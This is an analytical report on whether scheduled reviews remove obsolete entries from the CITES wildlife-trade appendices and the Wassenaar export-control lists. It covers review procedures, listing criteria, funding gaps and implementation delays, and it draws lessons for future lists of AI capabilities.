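# Do scheduled reviews remove obsolete entries from control lists? CITES, Wassenaar and AI capability lists

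## What a control list is and how its entries become obsolete

A control list is an agreed list of items whose trade, transfer or use states restrict. Each entry names a species or group of species, a good, a technology, a performance limit or a capability. An entry can stay on the list after the reason for it has gone. The last confirmed sighting of a Caribbean monk seal was in 1952. Governments put the seal on the strictest part of the list under CITES, the main wildlife trade treaty, in 1975 and removed it in December 2025. CITES's *Consultation with range States on a proposal to delete the extinct species* (2025), the notice that carried Mexico's proposal to delete the seal, reports only one shipment in the trade records for that whole period. It consisted of six specimens older than the treaty, sent from the United States to Germany for research in 2009.

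An entry is obsolete when it no longer meets the reason for listing it, or when controlling the item no longer has any effect. Many lists have a timetable for finding such entries. It is less clear whether a timetable is enough to get them removed, and the answer matters to anyone now drafting a treaty list of AI capabilities.

Once an item is listed, anyone who wants to sell or ship it first needs a permit or licence, which an official can refuse. Listing rarely amounts to a total ban.

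### CITES and the Wassenaar Arrangement

CITES, in full the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora, took effect in 1975 and now has 185 members, called Parties. It aims to keep international trade from threatening the survival of wild animals and plants. It covers more than 40,900 species, about 34,310 of them plants, according to *The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress. Appendix I lists species threatened with extinction. The treaty generally bars commercial trade in them, and any exception needs both import and export permits. Appendix II holds roughly 97% of listed species and allows commercial trade under an export permit, which the exporting country may grant only if the trade will not harm the species in the wild. A single country can put a species on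 Appendix III to get other countries' help in controlling trade in it. The Parties amend Appendices I and II by a two-thirds majority at the Conference of the Parties (CoP), which meets about every three years. CITES is legally binding on the Parties, but according to the World Trade Organization (WTO), it sets only minimum standards, and each Party needs national legislation to apply them.

The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use items, which are civilian goods and technologies that also have military uses. It started work in 1996 as the successor to COCOM, the Cold War committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to communist states. Its 42 members, called Participating States, want to prevent destabilising build-ups of arms and to keep listed items away from terrorists. According to the WTO's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a description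 by the Arrangement's Secretariat, one list has 22 categories of military equipment and the other has more than 1,000 dual-use items. Members decide by consensus, and their decisions are politically but not legally binding. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, notes that the Arrangement is not based on a treaty and has no formal means of enforcing compliance. Each state decides on export licence applications on its own, weighing the destination, the buyer, the stated use and the sensitivity of the item. Members update the lists once a year, normally at a plenary meeting in December.

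### How an entry loses its point

The clearest case of an obsolete entry is one whose subject no longer exists. Specialists at the IUCN, the conservation union that keeps the Red List of threatened species, classed the Caribbean monk seal as extinct in 1986. From then on, the seal's entry had nothing to protect unless the species was rediscovered.

An entry can become obsolete when the listed item still exists but the danger that justified listing it has passed. *20th Meeting of the CITES Conference of the Parties (CITES CoP20)* (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025) reports that the bontebok, a South African antelope, had recovered well enough for the Parties to delete it from Appendix II in 2025. The Wassenaar members dropped entries for certain temperature sensors and for underwater vision and light systems because they now judge these items to have no military significance, according to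 the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). A species' recovery does not always make its entry obsolete, though, because Appendix II also includes species that need regulation only so that officials can control trade in others, typically ones that look similar.

Technology can overtake a performance limit, which is the number in an entry above which an item needs a licence. The number is chosen to cover only the few exceptional machines of the day, but a few years later ordinary machines exceed it, and the entry covers many items that nobody meant to control. The Wassenaar members, for example, loosened their limits on digital computers in 2013. Unlike the monk seal entry, which applied to almost nothing, an outdated computing limit produces more licence applications every year.

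Wide availability also makes a control ineffective. The item may be as dangerous as ever, but a buyer who fails to get a licence can get it elsewhere. Evans (2009), in an Oxford thesis on the Wassenaar Arrangement, names three assumptions behind export controls: that governments know whom to direct them against, that they can control the transfer of technology across borders, and that they can define the item. Wide availability makes the second assumption false. For similar reasons, the selection criteria for dual-use items, which the Wassenaar Arrangement (2018) reprints in its compilation of best practices, require members to consider whether states outside the Arrangement can supply the item and whether anyone can control its export effectively. For example, the dual-use list has a Cryptography Note, revised in 2012, that exempts encryption products on open retail sale.

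An entry that never met the criteria is a separate case, because nothing about it has changed. The Federal Register (2008), the US government's official journal, gives three grounds for removing a species from the US endangered species list, and the last covers this case: the species is extinct, it has recovered, or the original data or their interpretation were wrong. Group listings make such mistakes easier. UC Davis Library's *CITES-Listed Species* notes that CITES entries can cover whole groups, including parrots, cacti and orchids. A species can therefore be listed with its relatives without much scrutiny of its own. The Caribbean monk seal was listed in 1975 as part of its genus, alongside the Hawaiian and Mediterranean monk seals, two years after an aerial search of its old range had found none. It may well have been extinct already. No recovery or new product will prompt anyone to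 review entries like these, so someone has to go back and check the original case for listing.

### Removal, downgrade and relaxation

Removal means deleting an entry from the list, as happened to the bontebok. A downgrade moves an entry to a less strict part of the list. In 2025 the Parties downgraded the Guadalupe fur seal and a conifer, Parlatore's podocarp, from Appendix I to Appendix II. A relaxation keeps the entry where it is but narrows what it covers, for instance by raising a performance limit or exempting some products.

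The labels are a rough guide to how much trade a change allows. The US Fish and Wildlife Service's *CITES CoP20 Amendments to Appendices I and II* (2026) shows that the podocarp was downgraded to Appendix II with a zero export quota for wild-taken specimens in commercial trade, so wild trees still cannot be exported commercially. The saiga, an antelope of the Central Asian steppe, stayed on Appendix II, but Kazakhstan may now sell up to 30 tons of government-owned horn from its stockpile, under conditions, before the next CoP in 2028. Using removals and downgrades to measure how far trade was freed would therefore count the podocarp and miss the saiga.

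Changes also differ in what prompts them. A scheduled review checks existing entries on a fixed timetable, without waiting for a complaint or a crisis. For example, US officials opened a five-year review of the monk seal's listing on the US national list in November 2006, and the seal was off the list by 2011. A CITES resolution calls for the treaty's scientific committees and the range States (the countries where a species lives in the wild) to review listed species regularly, "subject to the availability of funds". The founding text of the Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) also commits members to reviewing the lists regularly in light of technological developments and experience.

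A member can also propose a change on its own initiative. At the 2025 CoP, South Africa asked the Parties to delete the giraffe populations of eight African countries from Appendix II. Senegal, Benin, Niger, Rwanda and others objected that enforcement would suffer, and the proposal failed. Members propose changes that matter to them, so an entry that bothers nobody can stay on the list unchanged for decades. In CITES, a change can involve both a review and a proposal. The monk seal was reviewed, but Mexico still had to put a proposal to the vote.

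An entry that expires unless members vote to renew it is removed if they cannot agree, whereas an entry under scheduled review stays. The saiga quota has a similar expiry, but it applies to a permission to trade instead of a restriction. The permission lasts only until the next CoP, and further trade will need a revised proposal.

### What mistakes cost in either direction

The burden of an obsolete entry depends heavily on whether anyone still trades the item. For the monk seal it was tiny. Museums hold specimens (the Smithsonian's natural history museum has 44), and moving one across a border required permits, but the records contain only the single shipment. The burden is greater for a good in everyday commerce. Ministry officials must read an application for each export, which leaves them less time for dangerous cases, and customs officers have one more item to recognise.

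Obsolete entries can also damage a control list's credibility, though this is harder to measure. When officials plainly do not take one control seriously, exporters have reason to doubt the rest. A recent US example is the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation on exports of advanced AI technology. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and had never enforced it, but the text stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed it. For those eighteen months, companies could not tell from the regulations alone that part of them was not being enforced.

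Removing an entry by mistake can do damage that a later vote cannot repair. Hunters may wipe out a species before the next CoP can relist it, and an exported sensor cannot be called back. Under a precautionary CITES rule, the Parties should not delete a possibly extinct species from Appendix I if trade might affect it on rediscovery. Removal can also harm other listed species if traders pass them off as the newly unprotected one. In its proposal to delete the monk seal, Mexico argued that commercial trade in a rediscovered seal was very unlikely, that national laws protecting marine mammals would still apply in most of its former range, and that trade in look-alike species was low and would not rise. The Center for Biological Diversity, a US conservation group, still opposed the deletion.

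This caution is reasonable for almost any single entry, because keeping the entry is a small burden and dropping it might possibly do a lot of harm. But the same caution, applied to thousands of entries one at a time, produces a list that hardly ever gets shorter. The 2025 CoP added 77 species to the CITES Appendices and removed two.

### Measuring whether a review works

Three measures allow comparison between such different lists: removals as a share of all entries, removals as a share of completed reviews, and total delay, which is the time between an entry becoming obsolete and its removal taking legal effect.

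The two shares can point in opposite directions. Take two invented lists of 1,000 entries each, over the same ten years.

| | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Completed reviews | 20 | 500 |
| Removals | 10 | 50 |
| Removals as a share of all entries | 1% | 5% |
| Removals as a share of completed reviews | 50% | 10% |

List A has five times List B's removal rate per review but only a fifth of its removal rate per entry. The share of all entries removed equals the share reviewed multiplied by the share of reviews that end in removal: 2% × 50% = 1% for List A, and 50% × 10% = 5% for List B. If 100 of each list's 1,000 entries were obsolete at the start, and every removal was correct, List A still has 90 obsolete entries and List B has 50. List A's reviewers may have picked the most obvious cases, so a high rate per review is weak evidence that few obsolete entries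 remain. A low rate per entry is also weak evidence of failure, since the list may have held few obsolete entries to begin with.

The number of removals also depends on the unit counted. The monk seal shared a genus entry with two living relatives, so a count by species shows a removal where a count by lines might show none. Some official indicators count confirmations instead of removals. SSN's *Summary of Issues to Be Discussed at the Thirty-Third Meeting* (2024), a briefing by a coalition of conservation groups, quotes an indicator for the number and proportion of listed species that periodic reviews or amendment proposals have found to meet the criteria. A species that failed the criteria and stayed on the list would lower this indicator, which would not show how long the species had stayed.

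Total delay fills that gap, but its starting date is hard to determine. If the monk seal entry became obsolete in 1986, when the IUCN specialists classed the animal as extinct, the delay was about forty years. If there were no seals left in 1975, it was more than fifty. The end date is clearer, because CITES amendments normally take effect 90 days after the meeting closes, which put the effective date in this case at 5 March 2026. With either starting date, nearly all of the delay came before the vote.

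Wassenaar decisions take longer to come into effect, and the delay varies by country. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the European Commission updated the EU's dual-use list in September 2026, about nine months after the plenary, to match the 2025 decisions. Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* describes how national laws differed around 2013. Israel's law referred to the list "as periodically updated", so changes applied at once, while South Africa's referred to the 2010 edition, so changes would not apply until the schedule was amended. The guide was concerned with late additions, but deletions go through the same schedule, and exporters still need a licence until it is amended.

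## How the CITES Periodic Review works

CITES uses its scheduled review, the Periodic Review of the Appendices, to catch entries that no government has much reason to propose changing. The Animals Committee and the Plants Committee, both scientific committees, run the review. They can recommend a change, but only the CoP can make it. The rules are in Resolution Conf. 14.8, which the Parties adopted in 2007 and amended in 2013, 2016, 2022 and 2025.

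### How the committees choose species

Under *Resolution Conf. 14.8 (Rev. CoP19)*, the 2022 version, the committees normally set a schedule after every second CoP. Each committee picks its species at its first meeting after that CoP and has about six years, until the CoP after next, to get them reviewed. Neither committee needs approval from the Standing Committee, which oversees the treaty between CoPs.

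Because there are so many listed species to choose from, the committees start with a screening of trade records. If it has the money, the Secretariat does the screening or hires consultants to do it. For the latest round it hired the UN Environment Programme's World Conservation Monitoring Centre (UNEP-WCMC). The screening checks whether the past ten years' records show any legal international trade in each species, excluding trade in captive-bred animals and artificially propagated plants. The next step depends on the result and the species' current Appendix.

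| | Legal trade, mainly from the wild | Little or no such trade |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix I | Check the sources and purposes of the trade, to see whether officials are applying the Appendix I rules properly | Consider a review of whether the species belongs on Appendix I |
| Appendix II | Look for species that the IUCN rates as highly threatened or, at the other end, of least concern | Recommend a review of whether the species belongs on Appendix II |

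UNEP-WCMC then summarises each species' trade since its first listing, its IUCN category, its range States and the date of listing. The summary also gives the criteria under which the Parties listed the species, "if known", though the criteria for some of the oldest entries may be unknown.

In practice, the screening steers the committees towards species that are rarely traded. CITES's *Summary record* (2024), the minutes of the Animals Committee's July 2024 meeting, shows that the committee chose six animals, all with little or no recorded trade. It passed over the traded Appendix II species because it had discussed them at length the year before. It asked the Secretariat to check the permits for three traded Appendix I species (the scarlet macaw, the gorilla and the chimpanzee) with the governments concerned, but did not question their listing.

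This makes some sense, since trade is unlikely to threaten a species that nobody trades. But it means that the entries reviewed are those that burden traders least. A lack of legal trade is also hard to interpret for an Appendix I species, because the listing is meant to stop commercial trade. The Animals Committee noted that information on illegal trade would help it choose. The records of legal trade contain mistakes too. The 2024 tables showed trade in ten Mediterranean monk seal tusks, which Japan explained were narwhal tusks recorded under the wrong name.

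The committees should not pick a species that was the subject of a listing proposal at any of the last three CoPs, whether or not the proposal passed, or one that had a periodic review in the last ten years. They also leave out species under another CITES review, such as the Review of Significant Trade, which checks whether exports of Appendix II species are sustainable. Great whales are exempt from periodic review while the International Whaling Commission's moratorium on whaling is in place.

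These exclusions save the committees from repeating recent work, but a failed proposal can keep an entry out of the scheduled review for about nine years. The original 2007 resolution, CITES's *Periodic Review of the Appendices*, set a shorter exclusion period, covering proposals at the last two CoPs, and did not exempt great whales.

### The search for a volunteer

The Secretariat sends the proposed list to all Parties. Range States have 60 days to say whether they support a review and whether they want to carry it out. The committees listen to objections, though the resolution gives Range States no formal veto. In July 2024 India told the Animals Committee that a review of an egg-eating snake, *Elachistodon westermanni*, was unnecessary because Indian law already gave it the highest protection, and the final list did not include the snake.

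Nobody is required to write the review. The resolution encourages the committees to work with graduate students and IUCN specialists, and to look for funding, including from importing countries. Colombia, for example, offered to review a toucan with support from the United States. If nobody volunteers within two consecutive intervals between CoPs, the committee drops the species from the review and the entry stays on its Appendix.

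In 2024 seven species that the committees had chosen in July 2017 reached this point, including the ostrich, a Brazilian cactus and the Atitlán grebe, a water bird from Guatemala. The minutes list "no volunteer" as the reason for dropping the grebe, with a note in brackets that the species is extinct. Its review would presumably have been short, but it still needed a volunteer to write it.

*Balmea stormiae*, a flowering tree, had been under review even longer, since 2005, according to CITES's *Periodic Review of the Appendices* (2016), a report by the two committee chairs. In July 2015 Mexico asked Guatemala whether it could do the review. Guatemala did not reply, and that October the Plants Committee agreed that the tree should come off the review list.

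The volunteer rule keeps the committees from accumulating reviews that nobody will do, but it also makes the review depend on the governments that had not proposed a change. A range State gains little from spending staff time on a species that nobody trades.

### From the review to a vote

A reviewer writes a working paper, ideally in the format of a proposal to amend the Appendices, so that a government can later submit it with little extra work. The paper must make a recommendation and justify it under the treaty's listing criteria. The Secretariat tells the range States about the paper before the committee meets. The committees may also assess reviews that a Party has done on its own.

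A committee can send a review back for revision. In 2014 the Plants Committee found that it had too little information to judge Madagascar's reviews of 17 aloes and 10 spurges, so it asked for a revised version. The next year it concluded that all 27 should stay on Appendix I.

If satisfied, the committee recommends keeping the species where it is, transferring it to another Appendix or deleting it, and reports its conclusion to the CoP. A recommendation for change has no effect until someone turns it into a proposal. The Secretariat first invites the range States to submit one. If none is willing, the committee may ask for the proposal to be submitted by the Depositary Government, Switzerland, which keeps the official text of the treaty. In that case, the proposal must include the range States' comments.

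Resolution Conf. 14.8 refers to an older resolution, Conf. 11.1, for the details of this fallback, but the Parties have since repealed Conf. 11.1. The Secretariat notes in a footnote that its replacement no longer contains these provisions. Switzerland can still make proposals, as any Party can, but committees don't have to ask it to.

Under the treaty, proposals must reach the Secretariat at least 150 days before the CoP opens. The Secretariat circulated the proposals for the November 2022 CoP on 8 July (UK government, 2024). Proposals then need the usual two-thirds vote, and those adopted take effect after the usual 90-day wait.

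### What the listing criteria require before a removal

The committees and the CoP judge each species against the criteria in Resolution Conf. 9.24, which the Parties adopted in 1994. At the same time, the Parties recommended a full check of the criteria's scientific validity before the 12th CoP, according to the preamble of CITES's *Resolution Conf. 9.24 (Rev. CoP16)*.

Annex 1 contains the biological tests for Appendix I. Broadly, a species qualifies if trade affects or may affect it and its wild population is small, restricted in area or markedly reduced. Before removing a species that fails these tests from the list, the Parties must also apply the precautionary measures in Annex 4, under which they should resolve uncertainty in favour of conservation.

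Under the most important of these measures for removals, an Appendix I species must normally move to Appendix II before it can be removed. It must stay in Appendix II for at least two intervals between CoPs, about six years, while the Parties monitor the effects of trade.

A species can move from Appendix I to Appendix II if it is not in demand for international trade and the transfer is unlikely to stimulate trade in other Appendix I species or make enforcement harder for them. If there is demand, the CoP must be satisfied with the range States' management and enforcement, or the proposal must include a safeguard such as an export quota. The Parties should not delete a species from Appendix II if it would probably qualify for listing again in the near future.

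In 2024, for example, Mexico told the Animals Committee that there were 34,000 to 44,000 Guadalupe fur seals and that numbers were rising. It recommended moving the species to Appendix II, citing Annex 4, and the 2025 CoP agreed. If CoPs continue to meet every three years, the Parties cannot normally delete the species from the Appendices before about 2031, however well it does.

Extinct species have separate rules in Annex 4, and the Caribbean monk seal was removed directly from Appendix I. Its deletion was not automatic, even though it was extinct. When the Animals Committee discussed the case, Humane Society International, an animal welfare group, suggested keeping the seal on the list with the note "possibly extinct".

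The waiting period makes sense for a living animal with valuable fur, because demand may return once trade becomes legal. If a species has never been traded, six years of monitoring will probably record no trade, so the wait is harder to justify.

### How long the process takes

Recent meeting dates show roughly how quickly a species could be removed. The CoP that should have opened the latest review period ended in November 2022. The committees met in June 2023 and July 2024, and the next CoP ended in December 2025. A species chosen in June 2023, with a volunteer ready to start, could therefore have been off Appendix II by March 2026.

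The usual route is longer. In CITES's *Revision of Resolution Conf. 14.8 (Rev. CoP16) on Periodic Review of species* (2016), the Secretariat commented that governments typically volunteer before the first of the two CoPs and that a full cycle usually takes six years. The times below are counted from the CoP that opens the review period. Times for the usual route are based on the review reaching the committee one CoP later than on the shortest route.

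| Step | Shortest route | Usual route |
|---|---|---|
| Committee chooses the species | 7 months | 7 months |
| Range States' 60 days end | 9 months | 9 months |
| Committee considers the review | 20 months | 56 months |
| Deadline for proposals | 31 months | 67 months |
| CoP votes | 36 months | 72 months |
| Change takes effect | 39 months | 75 months |

At the end of either column, an Appendix I species is normally only downgraded to Appendix II. Removing it takes two more intervals between CoPs, or about six years, so the whole process takes at least nine years and more often twelve.

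The total delay can be even longer if an entry becomes obsolete just after the committees have made their selection, because the next selection is six years later. On the usual route, removal from Appendix II would then take effect nearly 12 years after the entry became obsolete, and removal of an Appendix I species nearly 18 years after. This assumes that the committee picks the species at the first opportunity and that someone volunteers to review it.

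A government that presents a finished review can avoid much of the wait. Mexico presented its fur seal review in July 2024, and the downgrade took effect 20 months later. By contrast, *Tillandsia mauryana*, a Mexican air plant, was on the list for the 2004–2010 review period. The Plants Committee considered the review in 2014 and recommended deletion, which Mexico was to propose at the 2016 CoP.

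### The 2016 revision

The original resolution required more follow-up from the committees. If a committee agreed that a species should be moved to another Appendix or removed altogether, it had to prepare a proposal or arrange for one. If no range State would submit the proposal, the Secretariat had to ask the Depositary Government to do so, and the proposal had to go to the CoP for decision.

In May 2014 the two committees met jointly and, in their chairs' words, shared "experiences and frustrations" with the process. The Parties adopted the resulting revision in 2016, making the committees' own proposals optional. A committee must still report every review to the CoP, but if it recommends a removal and no range State proposes it, the committee doesn't have to propose it either.

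The revision also defined success. The committees described the objective as having every species on the appropriate Appendix, so a review succeeds if it finds a species correctly listed, or if it finds one wrongly listed and the Parties adopt a proposal to correct the listing. This is a sensible definition for a scientific check, and the chairs argued that even a review that changes nothing can give range States useful advice. But the Periodic Review can meet this standard for years without removing any species from the Appendices.

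The Secretariat was lukewarm. It thought the revision would make the purpose clearer but was unlikely to simplify the process or speed it up much. It also warned that reviews would become rarer. The committees would normally choose species only after every second CoP, and even if few or no volunteers came forward at first, they would not choose new ones until the whole period had run out. This might "further reduce the outputs" of the process. (In a later paper the Secretariat dated the two-CoP cycle to 2013, but its 2016 comments treat it as new.)

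### Money, and the 2025 amendment

The committee chairs had told the 2016 CoP that their revision would cost nothing extra, but the Secretariat disagreed. It had no core funding for the screening or for the database of reviews that the resolution requires, and it put the cost at perhaps $50,000 to $75,000 for the three years to the next CoP.

In 2023, the committees were due to choose species for the next period, but CITES's *Periodic Review of species included in Appendices I and II* (2023) reports that the Secretariat had not found the money for the screening. Without the screening, the committees had no tables of species to choose from and set no schedule. CITES's *Selection of species for the Periodic Review* (2024) reports that the United States later paid for it. The selection moved to July 2024, 13 months late, but the period for reviewing the chosen species still ends with the 2028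 CoP.

The $75,000 for the screening is less than 0.4% of the budget of about $21.2 million that the Parties approved in 2025 for the next three years, according to figures from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The Parties could easily have paid for the screening out of the core budget, but they had left it to donors. In February 2025 the United States asked the Standing Committee whether the Secretariat had looked for other ways to fund the review. The Secretariat answered that it still depended on outside money and would welcome suggestions, according to CITES.

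The committees were also supposed to leave out any species whose status, range and trade had clearly not changed and whose listing could not possibly need amending. In the 2024 selection, UNEP-WCMC excluded no species on this ground because there was no agreed method for defining "no change". The Secretariat suggested that the committees study the question until the 2028 CoP. The Animals Committee's representative for North America proposed deleting the rule instead, and the two committees agreed to put the deletion to the CoP, although Japan thought it too early to amend the resolution.

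At the 2025 CoP, the Animals Committee recommended an amendment to Resolution Conf. 14.8, presumably this deletion. New Zealand and the EU supported it. China objected that it might burden the review, but the Parties adopted the amendment. *Periodic Review of species included in Appendices I and II*, a page on InforMEA, the UN's portal for environmental treaties, now lists the 2025 version as active.

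If the amendment was this deletion, China's worry is reasonable in principle, because fewer exclusions leave more species to consider, but the 2024 screening had already omitted the rule. Dropping it may also help with entries that were wrong from the start. The status, range and trade of such a species may not have changed in fifty years, so a quick check for "no change" could have excluded the entries that most needed review.

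The Periodic Review was on the Animals Committee's agenda again in Geneva in July 2026 (Earthmind, *Is CITES AC34 supporting GBF Target 5?*, 2026). Any proposal based on the 2024 selection must reach the Secretariat at least 150 days before the 2028 CoP opens.

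## How the Wassenaar annual list review works

A Participating State that wants to add, change or remove an entry on the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists writes a proposal, and the change goes through only if no other member objects. No scientific committee picks the entries to review, as one does for species in CITES. *Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014) describes the procedure in detail and counts about 60 proposals in an average year, most of them to modify an entry.

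### The yearly cycle

A state proposing a change fills in a form with thirteen sections. It sets out the current text and the text it wants, gives a technical justification, and assesses the item against the selection criteria. The state usually uploads the form to a secure system in early March. The Secretariat then compiles the earlier changes to that part of the list and the reasons for them.

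The Experts Group, where national technical experts negotiate the lists, holds two formal sessions a year of about two weeks each, with informal talks in between. Evans puts the first session in March or April in one passage and in June in another. The second is in September. At the first session the experts agree quickly on some proposals and set up technical working groups for the harder ones. The session ends with a poll of each state's position on each proposal. Over the summer the delegations negotiate wording and numbers, and in September they try to agree on a text.

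Agreed text goes to the Plenary, which meets for two days, usually in early December. If the experts can't agree, they drop the proposal or take it up again the next year. By an unwritten rule, a proposal can remain under consideration for only three years, after which its sponsor must withdraw and rewrite it.

The Plenary decides by consensus, and most of the officials there took no part in the technical talks, so the experts try to resolve political objections before it meets in December. They don't always succeed. Evans notes that in export control regimes generally, several states have vetoed a whole year's list changes to make a wider political point.

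A veto keeps old controls in place more effectively than it prevents new ones. If one member blocks a new entry, the others can still control the item under their own laws. The EU's 2025 list update, for example, addressed some risks on which the regimes' members had not agreed unanimously, according to the University of Liège (2025). But the others remain committed to controlling an item if one member blocks its removal.

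### Who takes part, and what they keep secret

Most delegates come from ministries of defence, trade or foreign affairs. When Evans wrote, the United States, Britain and Russia typically sent ten or more, Canada and Sweden sent one or two, and Latvia, Luxembourg and Malta rarely sent anyone. EU officials attend as part of the delegation of the country holding the EU presidency.

Companies that have to apply for licences often suggest removals, but only a government can propose one. The US Commerce Department holds regular advisory meetings where companies, academics and campaign groups can suggest changes. For rarely amended parts of a list, an email or phone call to the responsible office may be enough. A company's expert can also join a national delegation for discussions of the company's technology, but must then represent the state. Companies in the room therefore usually want the same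 thing as their government.

The CITES Periodic Review largely lacks this kind of commercial pressure. A manufacturer that loses sales to a foreign competitor with no licence requirement has a strong reason to lobby its ministry, whereas hardly anyone is harmed by the listing of an extinct grebe.

Members keep their deliberations strictly confidential, according to the WTO, and the working groups' reports are also restricted. Members publish the lists and a yearly summary of changes, so outsiders can count removals. But outsiders normally can't see which removal proposals failed, and they can't calculate removals as a share of completed reviews. CITES committee minutes, by contrast, include reasons for dropping individual species. The most useful public explanations of Wassenaar changes are often in the national rules that apply them.

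Non-members also use the published lists. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), speaking as head of the Secretariat, recommended the munitions list to members of the Arms Trade Treaty as a template for their own. An obsolete entry can therefore spread to countries that had no say in keeping it.

### The selection criteria as arguments for removal

Members use the same criteria to list a dual-use item and to argue for removing one. The main test in the Wassenaar Arrangement's official text is whether the item is a "major or key" element in developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities. Members should also consider four other points:

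- whether states outside the Arrangement can supply the item
- whether members can control its export effectively
- whether they can specify it clearly and objectively
- whether another export control regime already covers it

Foreign availability is probably the easiest of these to support with evidence. In 2021 the members dropped fluorinated silicone fluids after market research indicated that countries outside the Arrangement had learned how to make them. The reasoning appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023), the US rule that applied most of the 2021 changes.

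The same rule removed a control on technical data for four manufacturing processes because the processes had come into common commercial use, for example in making golf clubs and cars. This reason also concerns controllability, because a government has little chance of containing know-how that is so widely used.

If members can't specify an item clearly, they have a reason to remove its entry, but widening the entry can also solve the problem. In 2021 they extended an entry on aircraft that launch space rockets to cover aircraft that launch sub-orbital craft, because the two may be indistinguishable.

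The last criterion allows members to remove items that duplicate another regime's controls, such as those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. These items should not normally be on the Wassenaar list unless members need extra coverage or have different concerns.

An entry that fails one of these four tests is not removed automatically, because members only have to weigh them. But the criteria set no waiting period like the six years that an Appendix I species must normally spend on Appendix II before removal, and the silicone fluids came off the list without an intermediate stage.

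### How an entry is written

Dual-use entries are nested, and each level narrows the one above. One entry for semiconductor lasers is numbered 6A005.d.1.b.1 on the US list, which largely follows the Wassenaar structure.

| Part of the number | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 6 | Sensors and lasers |
| A | Systems, equipment and components (other letters cover production equipment, materials, software and technology) |
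| 005 | Lasers, their components and optical equipment |
| d.1 | Semiconductor lasers |
| b | Individual "multiple-transverse mode" lasers, whose beams combine several light patterns |
| 1 | Average or continuous output power above 25 watts |

Wassenaar's drafting guidelines, which Evans quotes, call for measurements that industry already knows and advise against controls based on end use. A 30-watt laser of this type therefore needs a licence whether the buyer wants it for a factory or a weapon. A precise limit is easier to apply but goes out of date sooner. The limit was 15 watts until members raised it in the 2021 decisions because more powerful lasers had become readily available outside the Arrangement.

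Members can delete a single line from an entry and keep the rest, as they did with the silicone fluids and the manufacturing data. The US rule for 2021 deleted only one whole numbered entry from the national list, the one for steel military helmets. Since 2014 that entry had contained only a note that the control had moved elsewhere.

### What "annual review" means

The members meet every year to update the lists, but they don't have to check every entry. Evans points out that the Arrangement has no general sunset clause, which would make members reassess or remove each entry after a set time. The dual-use list has 1,000 or more items. Even if all 60 proposals in a year concerned different items on it, members would review at most about 6% of the list, and reviewing all of it would take about 17 years. The real share is probably lower, because some proposals add new items or concern the munitions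 list, and others return from previous years.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the control on manufacturing data had not changed since the list began in 1996. Members dropped it about 25 years later.

Members sometimes put a time limit on a single item through a "Validity Note", typically when they need to change the text immediately but haven't had time to consider the effects. Three of these notes were active in 2012. The proposal form also has a space for a review date.

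If members make no decision, the existing lists stay in force. According to NTI, members canceled all their 2020 meetings because of the pandemic, and the 2019 lists remained in effect. Members agreed on changes again in December 2021, though the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) describes the Plenary held in late 2022 as the first since 2019.

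The Wassenaar Arrangement's Plenary chair reported in the statement on 2025 that members had "continued a comprehensive and systematic review" of both lists. This may mean that experts are working through the lists section by section, in addition to handling proposals. But the statement gives no timetable, no count of entries checked and no explanation of how the work differs from the usual cycle. The Secretariat used similar language about 2022, so the review has probably been running for several years. The public evidence shows a guaranteed yearly meeting but no deadline for reviewing any particular entry.

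### How CoCom reviewed its lists

Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor, CoCom, kept three unpublished lists, for atomic, military and industrial items. Technical working groups reviewed them, and members made changes at least every few years, mostly to the industrial list. They made large cuts in 1954 and 1958, then left the lists largely unchanged for about two decades while requests for exceptions increased. Any member could veto a change, according to NTI. An outdated entry caused more trouble than it would today, because exporters of listed items needed CoCom's approval as well as their own government's.

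The biggest cut to the control lists in CoCom's last years came from a 1990 meeting of senior officials, which overrode the list review process then in place. The officials agreed to remove whole categories of technology and to replace the industrial list with a much shorter "Core List". Evans attributes this largely to the collapse of the Soviet bloc, though CoCom's slow licensing also played a part. Many of the removed entries had probably only just lost their purpose, so it would be unfair to blame the working groups for not removing all of them sooner.

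### From a Plenary decision to national law

According to Evans, Plenary decisions become national law immediately in countries that use the Wassenaar lists directly, but can take almost a year where officials have to translate or restructure the text. Recent delays in the United States, the EU and Britain have mostly been around a year.

| Decisions of | Applied by | Date of national change | Delay |
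|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | United States | 11 September 2020 | 21 months |
| December 2019 | United States (some changes) | 5 October 2020 | 10 months |
| December 2021 | United States (four new controls) | 15 August 2022 | 8 months |
| December 2021 | United States (most other changes) | 24 February 2023 | 14 months |
| December 2022 | United States | 18 October 2023 | 10½ months |
| December 2024 | EU | 14 November 2025 | 11 months |
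| December 2025 | EU | 19 November 2026 | 11½ months |
| December 2025 | United Kingdom | 1 December 2026 (planned) | 12 months |

The EU and the first two US dates are publication dates. Visual Compliance's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2018 Plenary Decisions Implementation* (2020) gives the date of the slowest US rule, and Inside Defense gives the date of the next one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) implemented four new controls on emerging technologies from the 2021 decisions first and left everything else for a later rule. All the removals and relaxations were in the later rule, so silicone fluids stayed on the US list for 14 months after the members agreed to drop them. A higher limit for computers took almost three weeks more, because US law requires 60 days' notice to Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023)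 applied the next year's changes more quickly.

The EU announces updates well before it publishes the legal text. The update that The Brussels Times reported in September 2026 appeared in the Official Journal only in November, according to *Check your material master*, a guide from the trade-software company AEB. The previous year's update also took about two months from adoption to publication.

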